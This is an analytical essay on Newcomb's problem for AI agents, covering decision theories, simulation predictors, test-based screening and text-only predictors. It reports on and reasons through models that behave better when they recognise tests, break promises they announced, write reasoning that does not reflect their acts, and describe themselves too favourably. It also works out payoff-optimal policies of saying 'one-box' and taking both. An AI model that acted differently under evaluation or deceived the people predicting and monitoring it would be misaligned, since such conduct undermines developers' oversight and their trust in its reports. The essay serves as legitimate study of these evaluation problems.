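The contradiction shows only that the most direct method fails. An agent with limited computing time has not yet proved what it will do, so it can consistently give some probability to each answer. Logical induction is one method for assigning such probabilities. But conditioning on one of the answers gives the kind of quantity that EDT uses, applied to logical facts. This quantity counts a correlation with the agent's model family just as it counts a simulation, and FDT has to distinguish them.

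Like FDT, CDT depends on a graph but doesn't specify how to draw it, as FDT's defenders can point out. But Pearl explains how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has an equally developed method for logical dependence.

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) is an attempt to provide one. It relies on a pattern that researchers already use to identify causal graphs, in which some variables become independent of each other once the values of others are known. The agent guesses which logical facts depend on which, checks whether its probabilities show the independences that the guess implies, and revises the guess until they do. If it already knows the facts too well for the check to work, it can return to an earlier state of belief from before it knew them. To evaluate an answer, it forgets any observations downstream of its output, cuts the arrows leading into the output,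 and conditions on the answer.

The family-based rival is a good test of this method. Within a family, knowing an agent's choice does not help anyone guess the forecast. Two graphs imply this pattern, and the probabilities of family, choice and forecast are not enough to tell which is right. In the first, the family influences both the choice and the forecast, and q is zero. In the second, the choice influences the family, which influences the forecast. A different output would then change the chance of a full box by 0.54, and FDT would recommend one box.

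*Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, and relies on the rich detail of real situations to tell them apart. That would work here. Suppose that the family depends partly on which developer won the operator's contract, and that the contract is independent of everything else. If the family influences the choice, the contract and the choice will be correlated. If the choice influenced the family instead, they would be uncorrelated unless one controlled for the family. Checking for this correlation can therefore rule out the graph that gives the wrong value of q.

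An alternative in the same essay would let the agent keep what it knows. It treats two logical facts as dependent if the shortest arguments for them share parts, so that proving one helps prove the other. By this test, a simulation of the agent would count as dependent, because the argument that the agent one-boxes is also most of the argument that the simulation does. The family-based forecast might not count as dependent. But the agent needs a probability to compare with K/M, and a measure of shared argument is not a probability.

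The procedure still begins with an intuitive guess about how the logical facts are connected. The essay concedes that a proper formalisation would have to work without this guess.

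## A predictor that runs a copy of the agent

A predictor that relies on statistics can raise its hit rate by sorting people into finer groups. Neal argues that this method cannot reach near-perfect accuracy, which he puts at something like 0.9999. Once the predictor considers details as fine as the connections between brain cells, each person is unlike anyone in its records. Some people's choices also depend on accidents, such as whether an old memory comes back to them or their pencil lead breaks halfway through a calculation. Neal thinks a predictor would have to scan these people's brains and then simulate their thoughts, along with the room they are thinking in, to forecast what they will choose.

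If an AI agent runs on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, a predictor can run an exact copy on a faster machine and know the agent's choice before the agent makes it. Nobody can do this to a human being, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical state. Neal guesses that a close simulation of a person is possible in principle, but that for some people it would quite often choose differently from the original.

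With AI agents, however, a predictor can be nearly perfect without running a simulation. If one developer trains agents that almost always one-box and another trains agents that almost always two-box, the predictor can forecast an agent's choice almost perfectly just by knowing who built it. Neal's argument assumes that members of any group differ and sometimes change their minds, which is true of people but may not be true of a model family.

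### The agent may be the simulation

Neal assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. A detailed simulation of a participant is then conscious and has thoughts just like hers, so a participant who knows how the predictor works cannot tell whether she is the real one. The real participant receives whatever is in the boxes she takes, while the simulation's decision determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box. The table shows what the real participant receives in each case.

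| Your choice | You are real, simulation took one | You are real, simulation took both | You are the simulation, real one takes one | You are the simulation, real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for two-boxing fails here. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if you are real, but it loses $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

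½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

and a CDT agent takes one box. The hit rate R does not enter the calculation. It does for an EDT agent, whose choice is also evidence of what the other participant does, and for whom the advantage is R × $999,000.

One-boxing can be better even if you are unlikely to be the simulation. If w is the probability that you are the simulation, one-boxing is better when w × M exceeds (1 − w) × K. At the usual stakes, this holds for any w above 1 in 1,001.

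Neal uses this result to defend CDT. One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost never wrong, but he thinks only a simulator could be that accurate, and CDT one-boxes against a simulator. He accepts that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the participant cannot be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes.

An FDT agent takes one box for its usual reason, that the simulation computes its own decision function, and doesn't have to consider whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If the simulation is faithful, the FDT agent expects $999,000 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing. This is twice CDT's figure because a CDT agent counts the effects of only one of the two participants' decisions.

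CDT and FDT can even have the same threshold. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation with probability q and otherwise uses a method unrelated to the agent. There is always one real participant and, on average, q simulated ones, so an agent that gives every possible participant equal weight should put the odds that it is simulated at q to 1. A CDT agent then one-boxes when q × M exceeds K, which is FDT's condition. Philosophers disagree about this way of counting. On the main alternative, the agent gives probability q to there being a simulation and divides that probability equally between the two participants. Its chance of being the simulation is then q/2, and CDT's threshold at the usual stakes rises from 0.001 to about 0.002.

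### An agent that is sure it is real

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), has heard many FDT supporters reply that you might be the simulation. The blogger finds this reply bizarre for two reasons. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then anyone who is conscious knows they are real. Second, decision theory generally assumes self-interest, so a simulated agent would care about what happens to itself, not about money that goes to someone else.

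The point about consciousness is a serious problem for Neal's version of CDT. Neal says that anyone who believes such simulations are unconscious should treat them like predictions from group statistics, and he takes both boxes against those predictions. The point doesn't undermine FDT's reason for one-boxing, because a faithful simulation, even an unconscious one, still carries out the steps that correspond to "I am conscious, so I am real, so I will take both boxes", and the predictor then leaves the box empty. FDT's supporters therefore don't need the reply that Bentham's Bulldog attacks.

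Neal agrees that if simulated participants cared nothing for real ones, a CDT agent should decide as though it were real and take both boxes. But he thinks such indifference would be strange in someone who is never sure which participant she is. He also doubts that it is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute, and anyone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future. The simulation needs to care only slightly about the real participant. If it values a dollar for the real participant at s dollars of its own, one-boxing is better when s exceeds K/M, which is a tenth of a cent on the dollar at the usual stakes. The question of self-interest does not arise for many AI agents, because an agent whose goal is to earn money for its operator wants the operator to have the million, whichever copy it is.

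Bentham's Bulldog also argues that FDT gives no verdict unless the simulation is exact. A predictor will usually run something that only resembles the agent's algorithm, such as an earlier Claude model in place of its successor. On this view, there is then no fact about whether a different output from one would mean a different output from the other. A developer can avoid this problem by running the same model instead of relying on tests of last month's version. Neal's argument for CDT doesn't depend on such a fact, because it uses only the ordinary effects of whoever is deciding, but it does require the agent to have real doubt about whether it is the copy.

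### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor with imperfect simulations might run several and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations in which participants deliberately randomise. Let every participant, real or simulated, take one box with probability p, and let each draw be independent. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

F = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

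and the real participant's expected payoff is

$1,000,000 × F + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The first term is the value of the opaque box, and the second is the value of the visible $1,000, which the participant collects only when she takes both. F rises with p at the rate 6p(1 − p), so the payoff is greatest when

6,000,000 × p(1 − p) = 1,000

p(1 − p) = 1/6,000

The relevant solution is p = 0.999833, so the agent takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.999999917, and the expected payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box.

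The agent can gain by occasionally taking both boxes because a single simulation that does so is no longer enough to empty the box. If e is the small probability of taking both, the agent gets the extra $1,000 with probability e, but it loses the million only when at least two of the three simulations take both, which has a probability of about 3e². With a single simulation, the agent would lose the million with probability e, and its best choice would be to one-box every time.

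The gain grows when the two prizes are closer in value or the predictor runs more simulations. If the opaque box's prize is $2,000, the participant should take both boxes 9.2% of the time and can expect $2,044. With five simulations and the original prizes, she should take both 0.58% of the time and gains $3.87. As the number of simulations increases, she can take both boxes almost half the time and still be nearly certain that most simulations will one-box, so the gain approaches $500. A predictor could prevent this by leaving the box empty whenever at least one simulation takes both.

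Participants have no reason to abandon the plan when their turn comes. Each has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. A simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing therefore beats two-boxing by

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at the same p as before. If everyone took one box slightly more often, two-boxing would become the better choice, and if they took one box slightly less often, one-boxing would.

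Neal concludes that it is wrong to treat real and simulated participants as one person who necessarily makes one choice. This doesn't count against FDT, because the theory doesn't require every copy to perform the same act. An FDT agent can treat the probability p as the output of its procedure. All the copies then share p, but each copy draws its act separately, and the agent arrives at Neal's answer.

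### What a developer has to reproduce

A developer can copy a model exactly, but the model's behavior also depends on what it reads, the random sampling of each word, and the files and tools around it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a simple way to reproduce much of this. The developer takes the opening parts of real past conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next response, and checks it for misconduct. The developer can then estimate the rate of misconduct before release and later compare it with what users encounter. Agents that use tools are the hardest to test this way, because the developer may have to rebuild outside systems that have changed since the original conversation.

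When the developer tests the agent only once, sharing random numbers between the test and the real run changes the developer's accuracy but not the agent's best choice. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9 and the developer runs it once before filling the box. If both runs use the same random numbers, the forecast is always right. If the draws are separate, it is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Either way, the box is full 90% of the time, and each additional percentage point of one-boxing gains the agent an average of $10,000 and costs it $10, so the agent should one-box every time. Reusing the random numbers matters when the developer runs several tests, because all the copies then act alike and the agent no longer gains from randomising.

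Differences in the inputs or the setting can reduce the forecast's accuracy more, because they may reveal to the agent that it is in a test. An agent that cares only about the payoff and can always tell a test from reality will take one box in the test and both in reality. It receives $1,001,000, and the developer's forecast is wrong every time even though the copy was exact. FDT and UDT agents do this as readily as CDT agents, because taking one box in a test and both in reality is a single policy, and it has the highest value.

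An agent's ability to tell tests from real cases is usually imperfect. Suppose 20% of tests and 90% of real cases look real to the agent. The agent can one-box every time, or one-box only when the situation looks like a test.

| Policy | Chance of a full box | Value if M is $1,000,000 | Value if M is $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one | 100% | $1,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Take one in apparent tests, otherwise both | 80% | $800,900 | $4,100 |
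| Always take both | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Write x for the share of tests that look real and y for the share of real cases that do. In a case that looks real, the agent should take one box when

x × M > y × K

With the figures above, one-boxing in apparently real cases earns more only if the opaque prize is more than 4.5 times the visible one. A CDT agent that is unsure whether it is being tested reaches the same threshold, since it should think an apparently real case 18% likely to be a test. At Newcomb's usual stakes, two-boxing in apparently real cases would earn more only if the agent mistook fewer than about one test in a thousand for a real case. With $4,000 in the opaque box, it earns more even at the error rates above. The agent then one-boxes in 80% of tests but only 10% of real cases, and the developer's hit rate falls to 26%, compared with 100% for an agent that always one-boxes.

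### Testing an agent that cannot remember its tests

A developer can try to raise x by making tests look real and running each one on a fresh copy of the agent that has no memory of the other tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses how much this achieves. In its model, a principal, such as the developer, decides whether to deploy an AI agent that may be misaligned. The agent can perform a good act or a bad one. The principal gains W from a good act in deployment and loses 1 from a bad one, and an aligned agent has the same payoffs. A misaligned agent gains B from the bad act and loses 1 from the good one. Everyone gets zero if the principal does not deploy the agent, and acts in tests have no direct payoff.

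The principal cannot punish the agent or restrict what it does once deployed. She can only run N tests and make deployment depend on the results. If agents can recognise a test, both kinds perform the good act until deployment, so she cannot use the tests to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues then suppose that every test looks like deployment and that the agent knows the rules but remembers none of its earlier runs, so it can't tell how many times it has already acted. It must therefore choose the good act with the same probability p in every run, with a separate random draw each time. They also assume that it follows the strategy that looked best at the outset, as a UDT agent would. A CDT agent can also follow that strategy if it gives equal weight to every run it might be in.

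Suppose the principal deploys the agent only if it performs the good act in all N tests. A misaligned agent then expects

pᴺ × [B(1 − p) − p]

If it always misbehaves, the principal never deploys it. If it always behaves well, it passes but loses 1. Its best choice lies in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) × B/(B + 1)

Randomising gained Neal's participant eight cents, whereas this agent can gain nothing without it. More tests make the agent behave well more often, but not often enough to stop its chance of passing from falling. With B = 9 and a single test, it behaves well, and so passes, 45% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well in 82% of runs but passes only 13% of the time. With 50 tests, it behaves well in 88% of runs and passes about once in 500 attempts.

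The principal can sometimes do better by deploying misaligned agents than by keeping them out. In this example, a misaligned agent is willing to be deployed if it has to behave well at most 90% of the time. If W is 1, the principal gains on average from any agent that behaves well more than half the time. She can therefore promise to deploy any agent whose share of good acts is at least some cutoff slightly below 90%. With enough tests, the misaligned agent aims just above the cutoff, passes almost every time and behaves well in nearly 90% of its deployments. If half of all agents are misaligned, the principal's expected payoff approaches 0.9, compared with 0.5 for perfect screening. In general, this approach beats screening when B exceeds 1/W.

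It works only if the principal can commit to the rule. If she would gain from deploying even a misaligned agent, she has no reason to reject any agent after the tests, and an agent that foresees this will misbehave. Without commitment, she can get no more than the payoff from perfect screening. In the example, two tests are enough to reach that payoff if B is greater than 1/W. Otherwise, she only approaches it as the number of tests grows.

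Chen and colleagues prove that even if agents recognise some tests, the principal can screen out misaligned ones almost perfectly, given enough tests, provided that anything an agent might observe in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. An agent may recognise most tests, as long as it can never be certain that it has been deployed. Recognition does make testing less efficient. If the agent in the example recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, it passes 50 tests 13.5% of the time, about as often as it would pass ten tests that it could not recognise.

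Instead of erasing the agent's memory, the principal can hide the number of tests. The agent remembers its earlier runs, but the principal chooses the number of tests at random, so any run might be the real one. This can work as well as erasing memory if the principal is committed to the random choice, but it is useless if she isn't. A misaligned agent that reaches the last possible run knows that the run is real and misbehaves. The principal foresees this and has learned nothing from the agent's good behaviour in the tests, so she has to rely on her initial opinion of the agent.

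### How often current models recognise tests

Models in 2026 recognise many tests, but laboratories measure this in different ways. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested ranged, across the models, from 57.0% to 83.7% for test cases and from 4.6% to 23.5% for real ones.

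The models did not use this knowledge as the payoff calculation would suggest. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, so a developer relying on the test would have expected too much misconduct. A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed a test. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% where it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. In another experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*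 adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates were wrong.

Anthropic looks for test recognition in the model's internal states as well as in what it writes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews records of automated behavioural tests using interpretability tools, which show something of a model's internal states. A judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the upper range of the scale in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much recognition changes the model's behaviour,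 or in which direction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its conduct in real settings harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's newest system card, which reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

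A small experiment suggests that recognising a test has begun to change models' behaviour in a way that would make them look safer than they are. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

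A developer who wants to use Chen and colleagues' scheme needs to know what share of tests a model takes for real use. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, the models did not mention a test in between 16% and 43% of test cases. That would leave plenty of useful cases if the models had noticed nothing in them, but they may have recognised some tests without saying so. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The developer also needs to know whether anything in real use would convince the model that it was not in a test, which none of these rates measures.

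## A predictor that can only forecast what the agent will write

An agent that recognises a test can take one box in the test and both boxes in real use. It can also write one thing and do another. Language models usually produce text before they act, such as a plan, a message to the other side, or step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought). A rival that cannot copy or inspect an agent may still have read enough of its writing to forecast what it will write next.

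Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has to write down what it will do before it chooses. A text-only predictor forecasts which choice the agent will endorse in writing, whatever the exact wording, and fills the opaque box if it forecasts "one-box". It has no other information about what the agent will actually do. The text could also be an essay on Newcomb's problem, a published policy or private reasoning.

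The blog post *Newcomb's Paradox* (2012) points out that someone could have fooled such a predictor by spending his life writing posts about how he would take only one box, then taking both for $1,001,000. It adds that no blog post can fool a predictor that has simulated every atom in the universe. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raised the same possibility for language models. It reported that the models said they would take one box, but noted that an agent facing a less reliable predictor gains by saying so and then taking both. It also asked how testimony differs from action in a language model.

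The predictor in the 2012 post reads text that already exists, so writing "one-box" causes it, in the ordinary sense, to fill the box. A predictor that forecasts the text fills the box or leaves it empty before the agent writes anything, so the text has no effect on what is in the box. A CDT agent may treat the two predictors very differently even if they are equally accurate.

### A hit rate made of two parts

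Let t be the probability that the predictor forecasts the text correctly, and f the probability that the agent's act matches its text. The prediction is right about the act if both of these hold or if neither does. If the two kinds of error are independent, the hit rate is

R = tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.9, this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. An EDT agent that knew only this figure would value one-boxing at $860,000 and two-boxing at $141,000.

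But suppose that 1,000 agents all write "one-box", and then 900 take one box and 100 take both. The predictor forecasts "one-box" for 95% of each group, so the one-boxers average $950,000 and the two-boxers $951,000. The hit rate is still 0.86, but the predictor's discrimination is zero. If half the agents had written "one-box" and half "two-box", with the same t and f, the discrimination would have been 0.72. R is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include how many agents write each text.

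An agent that can depart from its text has four policies to choose from.

| Policy | Expected value | With t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Write "one-box", take one | tM | $950,000 |
| Write "one-box", take both | tM + K | $951,000 |
| Write "two-box", take both | (1 − t)M + K | $51,000 |
| Write "two-box", take one | (1 − t)M | $50,000 |

If only money matters, the best policy whenever t is above one half is to write "one-box" and then take both boxes. An EDT agent arrives at this policy because, once it knows what it has written, its act gives no further evidence about what is in the box. FDT and UDT agents arrive at it because the predictor has modelled only their writing, so acting differently would not change the forecast.

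All four theories therefore recommend taking both boxes and disagree only about what to write. A CDT agent treats the forecast as already fixed, so it has no reason to write "one-box". If it writes "two-box" because that is what it intends, it gets $51,000 on average. An FDT agent writes "one-box" if the forecast depends at all on how its own procedure writes. If the forecast is based only on the fact that most language models endorse one-boxing, it doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, and the FDT agent is also indifferent to what it writes.

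### When the text and the act go together

Sometimes the agent's written reasoning produces its act, so it cannot reason its way to one choice and make the other. It can then only reason to one-boxing and one-box, or reason to two-boxing and two-box. These two policies compare as they did in the original problem, with t in place of R, so one-boxing is better when t exceeds 0.5005 at the usual stakes. When t = 0.95, one-boxing is worth $899,000 more than two-boxing on average.

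If what an agent writes only sometimes determines what it does, the agent has no reason to aim for one box. Suppose it writes "one-box" and then tries to take both, but its own text makes it take only one a fraction s of the time. It expects tM + (1 − s)K. For any s below 1, this is more than the tM it would expect from aiming for one box, even if s is so high that the agent takes one box in nearly every case.

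Honesty can rule out the same policies that are ruled out when the agent's reasoning produces its act. An agent that counts breaking its word as a loss of L keeps its word when L exceeds K, which is $1,000 at the usual stakes, however accurate the predictor is. An honest CDT agent chooses differently depending on whether the predictor reads what it writes or forecasts it. If the predictor reads, writing "one-box" causes the box to be full, which is worth far more than the $1,000 the agent must then leave behind. If the predictor forecasts, writing "one-box" only obliges the agent to give up $1,000, so it writes "two-box" and takes both boxes.

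| Agent | Predictor forecasts the text | Predictor reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, free to depart | writes either, takes both | writes "one-box", takes both |
| CDT, honest | writes "two-box", takes both | writes "one-box", takes one |
| EDT or FDT, free to depart | writes "one-box", takes both | writes "one-box", takes both |
| EDT or FDT, honest | writes "one-box", takes one | writes "one-box", takes one |

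The FDT entries in the middle column assume that the forecast depends on the agent's own way of writing. For an honest agent, this dependence must exceed K/M, because writing "one-box" now means giving up the visible prize.

The predictor may also be able to spot a planned departure. Let d be the probability that it notices such a plan and leaves the box empty. Writing "one-box" and taking both is then worth (1 − d)tM + K, and keeping to the text is better when

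d > K/(tM)

With t = 0.95, K/(tM) is about 0.00105 at the usual stakes and about 0.105 if the opaque prize is only ten times the visible one. A predictor that looks for plans will sometimes suspect an agent that has none. If it does so with probability e, the condition becomes d − e > K/(tM). A predictor that suspects 20% of agents with a plan and 15% of agents without one gives agents enough reason to be consistent at Newcomb's usual stakes, but not when the opaque prize is only ten times the visible one.

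### How often models do what they announce

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current models a public promise in one of six simple games and then let them act in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, which corresponds to an f of 0.434. The researchers wrote the promises themselves, so that every model would face the same incentives, but a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't choose. They also had another model grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually did not acknowledge that a promise was being broken, so a predictor that reads the reasoning may not find the plan there.

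A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. In groups of five, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in a game where the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. They broke only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Across the six games, the rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. A value of f measured in one situation is therefore a poor estimate of f in another, and a developer would have to measure it in something close to Newcomb's problem.

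Text can still be useful to a predictor when f is low. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents went against 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Anyone who knew this pattern could forecast their orders by reversing their announcements.

The private plans were much more revealing than the announcements. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written the departure in their plans more than 90% of the time. A predictor that could forecast GPT-5.2's private plan in the restaurant game could catch nearly every departure, while one that forecast only the announcement would nearly always be wrong about the order. But in a game where one agent has to volunteer to take a loss, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's departures from its announcements were in its plan. A d of 0.045 is about 43 times what consistency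 requires at Newcomb's stakes, but less than half of what it requires if the opaque prize is ten times the visible one.

These figures may overstate how closely plans and acts are linked, because the experiment showed each agent its plan again just before it acted. The plans are also only text. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's reliance on monitoring written reasoning because some reasoning never appears in the text.

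### Reputation

Agents in the repeated games could also earn a reputation, since they rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round of the restaurant game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round, although their low ratings of one another showed that they no longer believed the announcements.

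When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents in one group, nearly all of them began by saying they would order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were still ordering the expensive dish but announcing it honestly, and their trust in each other had risen. The corresponding change in Newcomb's problem would be for an agent that used to write "one-box" and take both boxes to write "two-box" and still take both.

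An agent with a reputation to protect would do better to one-box in Newcomb's problem, as it wrote it would, because a forecast of "one-box" is worth so much. If it two-boxes instead, others discover this with probability r and then treat it as a two-boxer in one later problem of the same kind. With t = 0.95, being treated that way costs it $899,000 in expectation, so keeping its word is better if r is above about 0.0011. A CDT agent can reason this way too, since the later loss is an ordinary effect of its act.

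Writing something down can also make an agent's behaviour steadier, even if the agent isn't considering its reputation. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models exchange non-binding messages before playing repeated games. The messages mostly made each model's later choices more persistent, but the size of the effect varied with the model and the setting, and it reversed in five cases. A model can also persist in breaking its word, so persistence alone does not raise f.

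### Does the reasoning produce the choice?

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the reasoning it writes before an answer is part of the input to that answer. But the reasoning may not determine the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the model's decision.

One common test puts a hint in the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such experiments, including some from 2025, and reports that models often follow a hint without saying so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed.

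According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but it can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. The choice between one box and two takes a single word, and a model that has read many arguments about Newcomb's problem may not need written steps to reach it. A developer could test whether the agent's act depends on its written reasoning by changing the conclusion from "one-box" to "two-box" before it acts. If the act changes every time, the agent has only the two consistent policies, and the threshold of 0.5005 applies.

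Training can probably make a model's explanations match its behaviour more closely. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, proposes changing the factors that a model cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Developers could reward models for passing this check. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models were trained to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They predicted substantially better than the untrained model, and the improvement carried over to tests with hints. How a developer asks for an explanation also matters. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained their decisions more faithfully, but that a prompt meant to draw out the model's rationale made the explanations look more human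 and reflect its decisions less well.

### How well one model predicts another

An agent's text is useful to a rival in practice if it helps the rival forecast what the agent will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other models saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it.

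Averaged over the five predictors, accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% across the predicted models without the explanation, and from 70% to 82% with it. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. If a predictor were this accurate for both choices in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would one-box at the usual stakes whether or not the predictor had the explanation. The explanation would change the agent's choice only if the opaque prize were between about 1.6 and 2.2 times the visible one.

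Some explanations made the forecasts worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations helped least with dilemmas like this one, removing only 6% of the predictors' errors, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. Newcomb's problem may be more like the moral dilemmas than the diabetes questions, since it too has no agreed answer for a model to learn.

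Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations written for users with chains of thought from the Qwen 3 model family. The explanations helped the predictors more, perhaps because the chains of thought were more than five times as long and the relevant points were harder to find. A predictor that can forecast an agent's private reasoning doesn't necessarily do better than one that forecasts its public explanation, at least when the agent has no reason to mislead anyone. An agent in Newcomb's problem has such a reason, and the researchers did not test models that had one.

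Randomness in the models' answers caused only a small part of the prediction errors. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have been right about 94% of the time for one model and 97% for another (calculated from the reported figures).

A model's general statements about itself are much less informative than its explanations of a particular decision. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They compared the replies with what the models did across nine sets of tests. They measured the match by correlation, where 1 means a forecast perfectly tracks which situations bring out the behaviour and 0 means it doesn't track them at all.

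| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing its past results | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast from the same results | 0.28 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

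The models also described themselves too favourably, giving rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three most advanced models described themselves no more accurately than the small ones did. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved their descriptions in narrow cases, but it also changed their behaviour, so they partly described how they had behaved before the training.

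These results seem to conflict with another finding by Mayne and colleagues. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the predictors did slightly worse, so the model's own explanation contained some information that the other model's did not. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that both findings can hold because the causes of a single answer are present in the computation that produces it, so a model may be able to report them, but no single computation contains how often a model does something across many situations. If they are right, a rival that wants to predict a one-off choice should try to forecast the agent's reasoning about that choice and pay little attention to its essays on decision theory.

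A rival might also predict the agent better by using a model similar to it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over why models trained to predict themselves outperformed other models trained to predict them. Some researchers attribute this to privileged access. Others found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and that this explains the whole advantage because a model most resembles itself.

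The most accurate forecast in the table is based on other models' behaviour. An FDT agent would treat it like a forecast based on the builder's name, unless those models share the agent's decision procedure.

### Omicron

The predictor in these puzzles is often called Omega, and one variant gives Omega a little sister called Omicron. Omicron cannot predict what you would draw if asked for a picture, but she can easily predict whether you will take one box or two. She has worked out only the small part of your thinking that settles simple decisions. Similarly, two people who would never draw the same picture may still make the same choice by the same calculation when they recognise the same simple game.

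Knowing more about an agent in general doesn't make a predictor more relevant to its choice. The text-only predictor might foresee an agent's essay on Newcomb's problem word for word, but if the agent can depart from what it writes, q for the act is zero. Omicron is nearly the opposite. She might forecast the essay badly, but her forecast of the agent's choice follows from its decision procedure, so q is near 1 and an FDT agent takes one box.

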